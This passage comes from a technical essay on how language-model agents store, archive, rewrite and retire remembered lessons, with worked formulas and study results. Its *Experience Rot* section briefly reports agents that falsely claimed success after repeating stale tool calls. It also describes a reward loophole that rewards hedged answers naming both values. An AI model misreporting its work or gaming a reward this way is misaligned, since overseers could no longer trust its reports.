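and deleting items with a negative score. Suppose a lesson saves five minutes whenever it applies, and the agent spends 12 seconds per task retrieving and reading it. If the lesson applies to 20% of tasks, it saves an average of 60 seconds per task, so its utility is 48 seconds. If it applies to only 2%, it saves six seconds and costs 12, and the agent would be better off without it.

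Language-model agents have the same problem. In Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), Claude models played the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese article about the report, the old model Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, item and character it came across. After about 10,000 steps it had 413 files in 225 folders and had won one of the badges that mark progress in the game. It then spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move. The much newer Fable 5 had nine files and four badges at about the same point.

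Fable 5 is a far stronger model than Sonnet 3.7, so its shorter notes can't explain the whole difference. But what it chose to write down also kept its notes from going stale. It left out anything the screen showed at every turn, such as the player's position and money, and kept plans and strategies that it couldn't look up. Many of Sonnet 3.7's files went out of date because they described a game that kept changing.

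Minton's score can also expose a stale lesson, because a lesson that has stopped working saves nothing, but the agent has to measure the saving again. Lesson B, about running test files one at a time, applies to every test run and once prevented a hang each time. If the agent keeps using its old estimate of the saving, the lesson will still have a high score long after the maintainers have repaired the parallel runner.

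### Smyth and Keane's deletion policy

In *Remembering To Forget*, Smyth and Keane (1995) argued that utility is a dangerous basis for deleting cases from a case-based system. Minton's program could solve every problem from first principles and used stored knowledge only to work faster, but a pure case-based system can't solve anything without cases. Deleting a rarely used case may permanently remove its ability to solve a whole class of problems. Smyth and Keane called the range of problems a system can solve its *competence* and designed a deletion policy to protect it.

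The policy uses two sets for each case c:

Coverage(c) = the problems that the system can solve by adapting c

Reachable(c) = the cases that the system can adapt to solve c

Nobody can list every future problem, so the policy treats the stored cases as a sample of them. It then puts each case in one of four classes:

- *Pivotal*: no other case can solve it.
- *Auxiliary*: another case can solve it, and that case covers everything it covers and more.
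- *Support*: it belongs to a group of cases with the same coverage, so the system needs only one of them.
- *Spanning*: its coverage overlaps with that of other cases and links them, so the system needs it only if it loses one of its neighbors.

Suppose a customer-service program has five solved problems in its memory. It can turn a full refund into a partial one by leaving out some items, and a partial refund into a price reduction by changing the amount, but it can't make both changes at once.

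| Case | Coverage | Reachable from | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cancel an order and refund all of it | 1, 2 | 1 | Pivotal |
| 2. Refund some of the items in an order | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | Spanning |
| 3. Refund part of an item's price | 3 | 2, 3 | Auxiliary |
| 4. Resend a lost parcel | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | Support |
| 5. Resend a damaged parcel | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | Support |

When the memory is full, the policy deletes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases and finally pivotal ones. Here it starts with case 3, because case 2 can still handle price reductions. Next it deletes case 4 or case 5, which leaves three cases, and the program can still solve all five problems. If the program needs more space, the policy deletes case 2, and the program can no longer reduce a price.

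The example also shows a weakness in using stored cases as a sample. Once the program deletes case 3, nothing in its memory shows that customers ask for price reductions. If it recalculated the classes from the remaining cases, case 2 would look auxiliary, because case 1 covers the only refund problems still on record. After each deletion, Smyth and Keane's system adjusts the classes with a few simple rules, mainly because recalculating everything would take too long.

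They tested the policy on a program that estimates house prices. The program began with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems, and could store at most 75. Its competence stayed at 100% with the new policy, but fell to 86% when it deleted cases at random and to 80% when it deleted those with the lowest utility. A policy that used the four classes first, then utility to choose within a class, also kept competence at 100%.

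A language-model agent falls between Minton's program and a pure case-based system. It can do many tasks without memory, so if it deleted lesson A, it would soon find the Refund button by itself. But it couldn't deduce which account is Ana's, or that a cleanup script once destroyed customer records during a backup. The pivotal lessons for such an agent are those that contain something it can't readily work out or look up.

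### Redundant cases and wrong ones

The policy removes redundant cases, which are not necessarily the stale ones. If the shop moves refunds to the Payments page, the solution in case 1 no longer works, but the policy still classes case 1 as pivotal and keeps it until last. The agent then works out how to reduce a price on the new page and stores the solution. Case 2 still appears to cover this problem, so the policy classes the new case as auxiliary. It would therefore delete the only up-to-date refund case before the stale ones.

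Smyth and Keane's test couldn't reveal this fault, because nothing in it changed over time. To avoid the fault, a system would have to check whether each old solution still works before calculating coverage. A case that now fails on the problems it used to solve covers nothing, however isolated it is. The system could then safely use the four classes to decide which of the remaining cases are redundant.

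Leake and Wilson (1999), in *When Experience Is Wrong*, identified two regularities that make reusing cases worthwhile. *Problem-solution regularity* means that similar problems have similar solutions, so an old solution is a useful starting point. *Problem-distribution regularity* means that new problems resemble old ones, so the system has relevant cases to reuse.

Problem-solution regularity and problem-distribution regularity can fail separately. Concept drift, such as a redesign of the refund panel, breaks problem-solution regularity, so the agent should change or retire old cases. If the shop starts selling subscriptions, the agent gets requests unlike any it has seen, which breaks problem-distribution regularity. The agent then needs new cases, and deleting old ones would make matters worse. Schack proposes *predictive case discovery*, in which a system anticipates the problems it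 will face and acquires cases for them in advance.

Schack also describes *flexible feature deletion*, which removes components of a case and keeps the rest. The purpose was to save space, but the idea suits lessons that are only partly stale. After the redesign, for example, the agent can delete the location from lesson A and keep the goal. Schack's later method first deletes components that the system could recover using its knowledge of how to adapt cases. An agent could similarly drop the position of a button before a rule about which customers qualify for a refund, because it can find the button again by looking at the page.

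### Why archiving can beat deleting

Smyth and Keane distinguish between removing knowledge permanently and hiding it from the problem solver temporarily. Archiving is a form of hiding. It avoids most of the utility problem, because the agent doesn't search its archive for every task, and it keeps the lesson available in case old conditions return. TEPA's revoked state, described earlier, works this way.

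*LongBusBench* (Hu and Wang, 2026) tested the value of this option on simulated bus routes from four Chinese cities. Buses tend to bunch because a late bus has more passengers to pick up, which delays it further, while the bus behind it has fewer and catches up. A controller can prevent this by holding some buses at stops for up to 90 seconds. Every 15 minutes, a language model chose one of seven programs: no holding, or one of six rules for spacing the buses evenly. Its memory system, MEMBus, kept a card for each program that summarized how well it had worked and under what conditions.

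In the test of stale experience, traffic and demand followed one regime for an hour, switched to another for four hours, and then returned to the first for three hours. The agent didn't know when the changes would happen. During the four-hour period, the program MEMBus had stored for the original regime was at least 10% worse than the best alternative. MEMBus adjusted the support for each card as new comparisons came in. When a card's support reached zero, MEMBus suspended it, so the agent no longer retrieved it, but it stayed in the archive. New supporting evidence could reactivate it.

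An agent with MEMBus took 2.47 hours to leave the stale program, compared with 3.75 hours for one with a memory modelled on ExpeL, which scores its insights up and down. When the original regime returned, agents that had left the program went back to it in 98% of cases with MEMBus and 12% with the ExpeL-style memory. Passengers waited 5.88% less with MEMBus in that last period and 3.00% less over the whole day.

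The researchers also added the system's parts one at a time, which allows a fairly direct comparison of archiving with deleting. With suspension but no reactivation, a suspended card could not return to use, much as if the agent had deleted it. Adding reactivation cut waiting by a further 7.12% in the last period but by just 1.12% over the whole day, because it helps only once an old regime returns.

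These gains are modest, and MEMBus was still slow to react. It took about ten of its 15-minute reviews to leave the stale program, which was more than half of the four-hour regime. The language model also contributed little. MEMBus recommends a program at each review, and waiting times were the same with every model Hu and Wang tried, because they all followed every correct recommendation.

Reactivation would be harder for a real bus company. MEMBus learns from paired comparisons, which score two programs from the same traffic state. A simulator can run the same moment twice, so it can supply evidence about a program the agent isn't using. On a real street, the hot stove effect could keep a suspended program from ever getting the evidence needed to reactivate it. An archived lesson therefore needs an occasional retest or a recorded condition for restoring it. For lesson B, the condition could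 be that someone has reinstalled the old version of the test runner.

Let r be the chance that the old conditions return, R the cost of relearning the lesson, v the cost of testing the archived copy before using it again, and k the cost of keeping it. Archiving beats deleting when

r · (R − v) > k.

Suppose lesson B would take an hour to relearn and five minutes to test, and there is a 5% chance that the old runner comes back. Archiving the lesson then saves only 2.75 minutes on average, but storing a sentence takes almost no space. If the text contains a password or personal details that someone has asked the agent to erase, the agent should delete it, because the harm from keeping it can exceed any time saved.

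Some products already keep such an archive. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Using agent memory*, every change to an agent's memory creates a version that nobody can alter, so a developer can recover the memory as it stood at any point. This makes mistakes reversible, but it doesn't show the agent when an old version has become useful again.

### Narrowing a lesson

Narrowing suits a lesson that still works in some situations but fails in others. A good condition for lesson B would be "if the test runner is older than version 5.3", because the agent can check the version before it acts and the release notes explain why the version matters.

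A condition without a reason behind it is much less reliable. Suppose a lesson has become worthless and succeeded only by luck in two of its last four uses. The agent checks 20 yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether it was morning or whether the customer had an account, for one that matches the results. A circumstance that is unrelated to the results and equally likely to be present or absent still has a one-in-eight chance of separating the successes from the failures perfectly. The chance that at least one of 20 such circumstances does so is 93%, so an agent that explains each failure after the event can almost always find an exception that seems to justify keeping the lesson. With five successes and five failures, the chance of finding at least one such circumstance drops to about 4%.

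Testing the new condition on later uses of the lesson gives better evidence than finding more explanations for earlier uses. If the condition matched the earlier failures only by coincidence, the narrowed lesson will still fail half the time, and it has only a 3% chance of succeeding in all of its next five uses. The agent should choose this test when it adds the condition. Otherwise it can respond to the next failure by adding another condition and restarting the count.

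An agent that adds an exception after every failure may keep narrowing a lesson and never retire it. It can use Minton's formula to decide when to stop. Each exception reduces the share of tasks the lesson applies to, but the agent still has to read the lesson, which is now longer. In the earlier example, a lesson that applied to 20% of tasks was worth 48 seconds per task. If exceptions cut its scope to 2%, reading it takes more time than it saves, and the agent should archive it even though what remains is true.

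The same applies to a condition that can no longer be met. If the shop has permanently dropped the old panel, the lesson "Click Refund in the Orders tab, if the panel has a Refund button there" will never mislead the agent, but it only takes up space.

An exception to a precaution needs stronger evidence than an exception to a shortcut. If the agent narrows lesson A too much, it only loses a shortcut, but an exception to lesson D would let it run the cleanup script during the nightly backup, which once destroyed customer records. Adding "except on weekends" would retire lesson D for two nights a week, so the agent should have the same evidence for those nights as it would need to retire the lesson altogether.

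MEMBus offers a more flexible alternative to a fixed condition. It stores each comparison with the operating conditions under which it was made. If it retrieves a comparison whose conditions don't quite match the present ones, it shows the language model which conditions differ or are unknown. The agent can then decide whether the differences matter, rather than having to guess in advance which ones will.

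### How repeated rewriting damages lessons

Rewriting seems to offer the most, since an agent could correct what is wrong in a lesson and keep the rest. Many memory systems have a language model revise their lessons after every task or batch of tasks. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tested how these revisions affect the lessons when nothing in the world changes.

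The experiment used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The researchers gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve just over half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds. Repeated rewriting was therefore not enough to cause the decline, which occurred when the model revised its lessons while seeing only part of the evidence.

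A further experiment on a set of similar puzzles separated the effects of editing, deleting and adding. GPT-5.4 received the same examples in the same order, but the researchers restricted what it could do with its memory.

| What the model could do with its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite entries in place | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
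| Only add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Letting the model delete entries as well as add them raised accuracy by 14 points, but it did 20.8 points worse when it could also edit them. When a lesson is faulty, this favors deleting the whole entry and writing a new one over editing the old text. Hiding the old entries while the model wrote new ones raised accuracy by 20 points, so mistakes in existing lessons also spread to new ones.

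Rewriting can damage a lesson by removing the conditions that make it true. In a simulated household, some tasks required the agent to pick up an object and put it somewhere, and others required it to clean the object first. As the model condensed its lessons, it lost this distinction, and lessons from one kind of task misled it on the other. Removing conditions is the opposite of narrowing, so a rewrite can undo earlier narrowing. If an agent limited lesson B to old versions of the runner, a later rewrite could shorten it to "run test files one at a time".

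If each rewrite of a lesson has a 2% chance of dropping a particular condition, the condition has only a 36% chance of surviving 50 rewrites. An agent that rewrites its memory every night would reach 50 rewrites in less than two months. It could reduce the risk by rewriting a lesson only when it has new evidence about it.

More capable models didn't solve the problem. The researchers gave four models full control over their memory in a coding agent, including the option to leave it unchanged. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without memory, 80% when its memory was at its best and 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so it kept less than half of its gain from memory. The other two models ended at or below their scores without memory.

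The puzzles never changed, so these experiments measured the harm of rewriting but not its benefit in correcting outdated lessons. They also favored the raw records, which never went out of date. After a redesign, a record of clicking Refund in the Orders tab is as misleading as the lesson drawn from it, and an agent that kept only records would have to notice which ones were outdated. The records are still worth keeping, with their dates, because the agent can use them to restore a condition that a rewrite has dropped.

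### Rewriting with the records at hand

Rewriting often helped in Anthropic's experiments. The company calls the process *dreaming* when a model reviews an agent's memory between tasks. According to Anthropic's documentation, a dream takes an existing memory and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions. The model checks the notes, merges duplicates and reorganizes them, then saves the result as a new, separate memory.

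In one test, from the Pokémon game, the player has to cross a mountain from west to east. A ledge near the western entrance drops the player back onto the road they came from. Claude wrongly noted that a landmark building was on the eastern side, so it believed it had already crossed. In the run that kept this note, Claude fell back to the earlier road three times and never reached the next city. In another run, a dream compared the note with the transcripts and corrected the mistake. Claude then walked back to the mountain and reached the city.

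This is a single example, and the note was wrong from the start rather than stale. The transcripts already contained the correct information, so careful reading was enough to find it. Dreaming would also help with lesson A, because transcripts from after the redesign would show the agent looking for a button that wasn't there. It would do little for lessons B and C, because their transcripts would show only successes and no trace of the change.

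Dreaming also worked on a much larger scale. Anthropic had Claude build a *wiki*, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 files of a software company it had bought. Over 128 sessions, Claude wrote and corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the original files. When Claude answered 25 questions using only the wiki, it met 13% of the grading criteria after two sessions and 48% after 128. With both the wiki and a search tool, it met 61%, compared with 53% for search alone.

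These results seem to contradict the puzzle experiments, where more updates made memory worse. The most likely explanation is that Claude could return to the original files in every session, whereas the model solving puzzles revised its lessons one example at a time. This is still a guess, because Anthropic didn't test whether the gains depended on checking the sources. The wiki also kept growing to cover new material, which would raise the score even if some older pages got worse.

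In a test with legal contracts, several copies of Claude built a wiki together and wrote the contract terms into one shared table. They overwrote one another's entries and left out some terms, and a brief based on the wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic then had Claude study the failures and revise its instructions. Under the new instructions, a single agent wrote the page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word, and the next brief covered more of the facts. Both changes reduced rewriting. An agent could treat a lesson's conditions the same way, quoting them exactly and rewriting only the text around them.

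How the agent first writes its lessons also matters. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude answered a series of questions about a database and could leave notes for later questions. Sonnet 4.6 left lists of untested guesses. Newer models usually wrote down a rule and how they knew it was right, which gives an agent something to check when it later rewrites the rule. 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, lists an average score for Claude Opus 5.5 of 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without. When Anthropic told two earlier models to record only their failures, those models lost most of the benefit of memory.

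A dream leaves the old memory intact, so a developer can run the agent on the same tasks with each version before switching. This trial will catch a rewrite that breaks common tasks, but it is weak evidence about rare dangers. If the rewrite had dropped lesson D, a trial of 20 nights would probably pass without an accident, and the damaged memory would look like an improvement because the agent no longer waited for the backup. The developer should therefore also compare the two texts to find any precautions the rewrite dropped.

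## Training an agent to judge whether a lesson still applies

Checking, narrowing and rewriting lessons all depend on the model recognizing when a lesson no longer fits, and instructions alone may not make it much better at this. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) silently changed tools that agents had learned to use. Experienced agents then failed most tasks, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. The experienced agents copied their earlier calls even when the tool's current definition showed the change, then reported success. Announcing the update barely helped. But agents needed experience to succeed when a tool's documentation was incomplete, so an agent that distrusted all its lessons would also do badly.

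Training may work better. A developer can train how an agent updates its memory, whether it uses a lesson it has retrieved, and how much evidence the system requires before it retires one. Work on updating and use mostly relies on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The main studies below use a version called GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and an attempt with reward R gets the advantage

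A = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes the model more likely to repeat choices from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat those from attempts with a negative one. If every attempt at a task earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task.

### Training how an agent updates its memory

In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) built a task in which a model reads a conversation one session at a time. After each session, it rewrites a short set of notes, normally limited to 300 characters, and never sees that session again. In one example, the user mentions settling in Chicago in the first session and moving to Atlanta in the fourth, with small talk in between. At the end, the model has to say where the user lives, using only its notes.

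This is difficult even for strong models. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of questions about changed facts correctly when it could read the whole conversation, but only 77% from its own notes. In a smaller test, with 25 questions about much longer conversations, GPT-4.1-mini scored 28% whether its notes could hold 300 characters or about 7,150.

The reward for an answer is

r = r_current + λ · r_stale.

The first term is 1 if the answer gives the current value and 0 otherwise. The second, weighted by λ, is −1 if the answer asserts a value the user has since replaced. Patel's reported training run used only the first term. Since a program scores answers by matching text, an answer that named both Chicago and Atlanta would have earned the full reward. The second term would close this loophole, but it could also punish a correct answer such as "Atlanta, after leaving Chicago".

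Patel trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 2,000 computer-generated conversations. Its average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97, and training stopped after 175 steps because nearly every attempt was succeeding. On 78 questions about more realistic conversations that it hadn't seen in training, the model went from 7 correct answers (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). The improvement is encouraging, but it comes from one training run and a difference of six questions, so chance could explain part of the gain.

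The training conversations also made the judgment too easy. Every conversation contained a change, and the latest statement on the subject was always right, so a model could earn the full reward by keeping the newest value, without learning to tell a real replacement from a passing remark. The user also announced each change, whereas nobody tells the agent in lesson C that Ana's phone number now belongs to someone else.

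In *DeltaMem*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for the contents of its memory instead of for answers based on it. They argue that answers are a poor signal because the answering model can fail even when the memory is right, and because a few questions can't cover every entry. Their training data include the memory that a perfect agent would have after each conversation. A program pairs the entries the agent changed with the ones it should have changed, then scores each pair by the share of required keywords that the agent's entry contains.

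Suppose the agent should have changed two entries but changed three. One contains all the required keywords, one contains half, and the third matches nothing, for a total of 1.5. *Precision*, the total divided by the number of changes the agent made, is 0.5. *Recall*, the total divided by the number it should have made, is 0.75. The score combines them as

2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6.

This score makes up 80% of the reward, and the rest depends on whether the agent used the right format and found the relevant old memories. The agent loses reward for making unnecessary changes as well as for missing necessary ones, so it can't do well by rewriting everything. On HaluMem, a test of memory systems, training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 31.8 to 41.5 for updating memories and from 62.5 to 66.4 for answering questions. Zep, an existing system without this training, scored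 higher for updating (47.3) but lower for answering (55.5).

To train on lessons this way, a developer has to know what the memory should contain after each change. This is easy in a simulator, where the developer makes the changes. DeltaMem's agent can only add and update entries, so it would need another operation before it could learn to retire one. Matching keywords is also risky for instructions. "Run the tests in parallel" and "Don't run the tests in parallel" contain the same keywords, so if the program paired them, the wrong lesson could receive a full score. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) describes a memory system that made this kind of reversal, storing the opposite of what it had read.

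### Training whether an agent uses a lesson

Even an agent with a perfectly maintained memory must decide whether a lesson fits its current task. *MemHarness* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to make this decision. Each memory comes with a description of the situation that produced it. The model compares that situation with the present one, then keeps, adapts or rejects the advice before choosing an action. The reward is 10 for completing the task and 0 for failing, plus at most 0.1 for following the required format. Nobody labels the decisions about memory as right or wrong, and every word the model writes in an attempt gets the same credit.

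Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Training and test conditions | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without memory | 76.4 | 66.1 |
| Trained with memories copied in unchanged | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| MemHarness | 85.2 | 75.6 |
| MemHarness, memory switched off for the test | 83.0 | 73.6 |

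MemHarness did best in both environments. When the researchers switched off its memory, it still kept about three quarters of its advantage over training without memory, so most of the benefit came from what the model had learned in training. The memories added only about two points.

To test the judgment directly, Wu and colleagues collected 1,000 cases per environment in which a memory fitted the situation, then had a language model change one fact so that the memory no longer fitted. In one household case, the memory advises looking for a mug on open surfaces after several drawers turn out to be empty, and the edit puts a mug in the drawer the agent has just opened. In a shopping case, the memory advises buying once the product meets every requirement, and the edit raises the price from $19.99 to $59.99, above the $50 limit.

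| Environment and situation | Kept unchanged | Adapted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, memory fits | 46.0% | 53.4% | 0.6% |
| ALFWorld, after the edit | 37.3% | 56.3% | 6.4% |
| WebShop, memory fits | 0.0% | 27.9% | 72.1% |
| WebShop, after the edit | 0.0% | 21.2% | 78.8% |

The edits had a limited effect on the model's behavior. In ALFWorld, the model rejected a memory about ten times as often after the edit, but it still kept more than a third of the unsuitable memories word for word. In WebShop, it rejected most memories whether or not they were suitable. If half of the memories were unsuitable, a rejected memory would be unsuitable 91% of the time in ALFWorld but only 52% in WebShop, barely better than chance.

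Counting only rejections understates the model's judgment, because adapting a memory can also be the right response to an edit. The researchers examined only what the model wrote about each memory and did not have it act, so it is unknown how many adaptations would have worked. The model does seem to compare the current situation with the one in which a memory was formed. When Wu and colleagues swapped each memory's description for one from a random memory, rejections rose from 8.7% to 13.3% in ALFWorld and from 56.0% to 63.3% in WebShop. Removing the description lowered success in ALFWorld from 85.2% to 80.0%, which is a good reason to store the original situation with a lesson.

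The reward probably explains much of the weak judgment. An agent that does almost as well without memory loses about two points by rejecting every memory, so the reward gives it little incentive to be more selective. The edited facts were also in plain view. A change like the repair of the test runner in lesson B would be harder to judge because the agent would have to look for it.

*COUNTERMEM* trains a separate program to choose one retrieved record or none, using a reward that depends on both whether the agent succeeds and how much interaction it needs. A reward for success alone would never teach an agent to drop lesson B, but adding a penalty for the extra eighteen minutes could lead it to try the parallel runner.

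A developer can also train the search that supplies the lessons. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) trains a retriever to rank valid memories above outdated or otherwise unsuitable ones, using pairs that contain one of each. However, this method requires correctly labeled pairs.

### Setting the threshold for retirement

SKILL.nb, the system that held up well when GitLab changed, learns when to retire a workflow without training a model. El Hattami and colleagues keep the language model fixed and use past records to choose numerical thresholds. They do this because retirement decisions are rare, experimenting with a store in active use is risky, and people can inspect a threshold.

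The evidence for retirement is the *repair burden*, which measures how much work has gone into keeping a workflow usable:

burden = (1/m) · Σ min(1, c_i / c_max)

Here m is the number of steps in the workflow, c_i is the number of tokens the system has used on successful repairs to step i, and c_max is the largest number of tokens used on any single repair in the past records. Suppose c_max is 10,000 and a workflow has four steps whose repairs have used 0, 1,000, 7,000 and 18,000 tokens. The steps count as 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 1, so the burden is 1.8/4 = 0.45. If the burden reaches the threshold, the system reviews the workflow and may then retire it, keeping a copy.

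A workflow that should be retired can still have a low burden. One step that constantly breaks can add at most 0.1 to the burden of a ten-step workflow, although a separate rule can switch that step from code to ordinary language. Only successful repairs count, so a workflow that nobody manages to repair builds up no burden. Lesson B also builds up no burden, because it never causes a failure.

To choose the threshold, the system replays past decisions. Each record includes the burden at the time, the resources the proposed action required, and whether later checks found that the action had worsened performance by more than an allowed margin. The system then determines which cases each possible threshold would have selected. If k of the n recorded cases are bad decisions that the threshold would have allowed, the observed rate is p = k/n.

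A low observed rate may be luck, so SKILL.nb uses the *Wilson upper bound*, a cautious estimate of how high the true rate could be:

U = ( p + z²/(2n) + z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. El Hattami and colleagues allow a threshold only if U is at most 5%. The table applies this rule to an invented record of 100 past cases.

| Burden threshold | Retirements it would have proposed | Bad ones | Observed rate | Upper bound | Allowed |
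|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 3 | 3% | 7.3% | No |
| 0.40 | 25 | 1 | 1% | 4.4% | Yes |
| 0.60 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 2.6% | Yes |

The system picks the allowed threshold with the lowest estimated maintenance cost. If that is 0.40, the workflow with a burden of 0.45 goes to review. A threshold of 0.25 isn't allowed, even though its observed rate is within the 5% limit, because 100 cases aren't enough to rule out a true rate above 5%.

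Even with no bad decisions, the rule requires 52 cases to bring the upper bound below 5%. SKILL.nb groups similar workflows and tries to give each group its own threshold. With these settings, a group with 51 cases and no bad decisions gets no threshold, so its decisions go to maintenance review. Oddly, a group with no cases can use the threshold calculated from all groups together.

The 5% limit also offers limited protection against false retirements, because the rate is the share of bad decisions among all recorded cases, not just retirements. At the threshold of 0.40, one of the 25 proposed retirements was bad, and the upper bound for that share is 16%. A threshold that led to only one proposed retirement in 100 cases would pass the test even if that retirement was wrong. A developer who wants to limit false retirements should calculate a separate bound for the share of proposed retirements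 that are bad.

El Hattami and colleagues state that replay gives no guarantee if the sites or the workload change in the future. It shows only how a threshold would have done on past cases. It also keeps the rest of the history fixed, even though a different threshold would have changed which workflows the system kept and what it learned next. Because the system tries many thresholds and chooses among those that pass, the 95% confidence doesn't strictly apply to the one it picks.

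In a test on 258 difficult tasks, SKILL.nb with group thresholds succeeded 38.3% of the time by the third round, compared with 27.1% for a version with loose fixed thresholds. But the versions also differed in their thresholds for creating workflows and turning steps into code, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of retirement. El Hattami and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover the store's growth better than its later correction.

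### Delayed and misplaced credit

The effect of retiring a lesson may appear long after the decision. An agent that deletes a lesson about renewing a yearly security certificate loses nothing until the next renewal. *Uni-Mem* (2026) describes the general problem that the reward arrives after a long series of memory operations, so it is hard to tell which ones contributed. It links each question to the events that contain the evidence for the answer and credits those events. *HiMPO* (2026) adds that a failed tool or a mistake in reasoning can make a good memory update look bad, because the attempt fails despite the update.

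Credit can also go to a lesson that does harm. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, call this the *memory-reward trap*. Let v₁ be the success rate when the agent has a particular memory and v₀ the rate on the same tasks without it. The memory's real contribution is θ = v₁ − v₀. But an agent that only records results sees

μ = v₁ + a,

where a is the kind of error seen with Memory Worth, caused by the difficulty of the tasks or by other memories retrieved at the same time. The trap occurs when θ is zero or negative but μ is above v₀.

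Suppose a lesson lowers success from 70% to 65%, but the agent mostly retrieves it for easy tasks and succeeds in 80% of them. The lesson then seems to raise success by 10 points when it lowers it by 5. Collecting more results doesn't correct this bias. Yang and colleagues show that the expected squared error in estimating v₁, the success rate with the lesson, from n results with variance σ² is a² + σ²/n, where a is the bias. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. In their experiments, making the agent try neglected memories more often gave it results for more of them but lowered its performance.

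A better remedy is to compare runs that start from the same point. *Memory-R2* (2026) restarts several attempts from one saved memory, so that differences in reward come from what the model does next, not from what it had already stored. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) credits each rewrite with the difference it makes over all the remaining tasks. A simulator could compare keeping a lesson with retiring it in the same way, but the runs have to be long enough for the lesson to matter. If a lesson applies to one task in 50, there is a 67% chance that a run of 20 tasks will include none where it applies.

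When such comparisons take too long, a developer can reward good decisions directly. *TRUSTMEM* uses a separate checker to rank possible memory changes. *TRUSTMEM* reports that without this ranking, training improved at first but then became unstable, and rewards dropped sharply.

### Distrust and learned schedules

A model can also learn a habit that earns a high reward in training but fails elsewhere, such as rejecting every lesson because all the lessons in training were stale. Even without such training, agents failed to act on up to half of the facts in some tasks when Mishra and Mishra gave them a full transcript of earlier sessions. The high rejection rate in WebShop may reflect a similar habit.

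If changes come at regular times, an agent could learn the timing instead of looking for evidence that a lesson is out of date. In StaleWorld, for example, the data change after the third run of each task. An agent trained on it could learn to rely on its notes for three runs and stop on the fourth. It would appear to have excellent judgment until the schedule changed.

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's memory can work when information goes out of date at regular intervals but fail when the intervals vary. Agents move through a series of corridors. At the start of each corridor, a new signal shows whether to turn left or right at the end and replaces the previous one. With five corridors of up to five steps, an agent with a memory called FFM, which fades old information by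 a fixed rule, succeeded 100% of the time when the corridors were equal in length and 3% when their lengths varied at random. An agent with an LSTM, a network that learns when to forget, succeeded 100% of the time in both cases.

These agents were small networks, not language models, and each was trained on the version it was tested on. The results don't prove that FFM had memorized a schedule, because varied lengths may just be harder to learn. But they show that success with regular timing is weak evidence that an agent can replace old information when the timing is unpredictable.

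### A proposed training mix

The following proposed mix draws on the findings above, but none of those studies tested it. Each of the four kinds of episode would make up a quarter of the training episodes.

| Episode | Example | Habit it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged world | The parallel test runner keeps deadlocking | Distrusting all lessons |
| Irrelevant change | A new version of the runner changes only the colors of its output | Retiring a lesson after any news |
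| Lasting change | A new version fixes the deadlock | Following old lessons forever |
| Returning regime | An administrator installs the fixed version, then goes back to the old one | Deleting lessons that the agent should archive |

*Towards Reversible Forgetting* (Yash, Roy and Bhattacharjee, 2026) points out that old regimes can return, for example in financial markets. Training episodes that model this have to last until the old regime returns, or the agent will never benefit from having kept a copy of the old lesson.

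When an episode contains a change, the timing of that change should vary. A simple method is to give each task the same small chance of bringing a change, so that the agent can't predict one by counting tasks. The wording of any news about changes should vary too, and irrelevant changes should be as noticeable as relevant ones. Otherwise the agent could learn to retire a lesson whenever it sees a release note. Each relevant change also has to leave evidence that the agent can find, for example by reading a version number or trying the runner. Without it, the agent can only learn to guess how often lessons stop applying.

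Lessons should make a large difference to the result, or the reward will be too weak to teach good judgment, as may have happened with MemHarness. Some tasks should depend on knowledge that the documentation leaves out. The share of stale lessons also matters. Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks without lessons, always succeeds with a valid lesson and always fails with a stale one. If 20% of the lessons it retrieves are stale, it succeeds 80% of the time whether it follows every lesson or rejects every lesson. If it follows only the valid ones, it succeeds 96% of the time, so training rewards it only for telling valid lessons from stale ones.

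The proposed mix comes close to this share. About 21% of uses involve a stale lesson if a lasting change comes halfway through its episode on average and a returning regime interrupts the old one for a third of its episode. The share should be lower for an agent that completes more tasks on its own. The developer should also make the episodes harder as the agent improves, since Patel's model stopped learning once it could solve nearly all of its episodes. New episodes could target specific mistakes, such as confusing an old state with the current one or storing too much, as the training questions in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) do.

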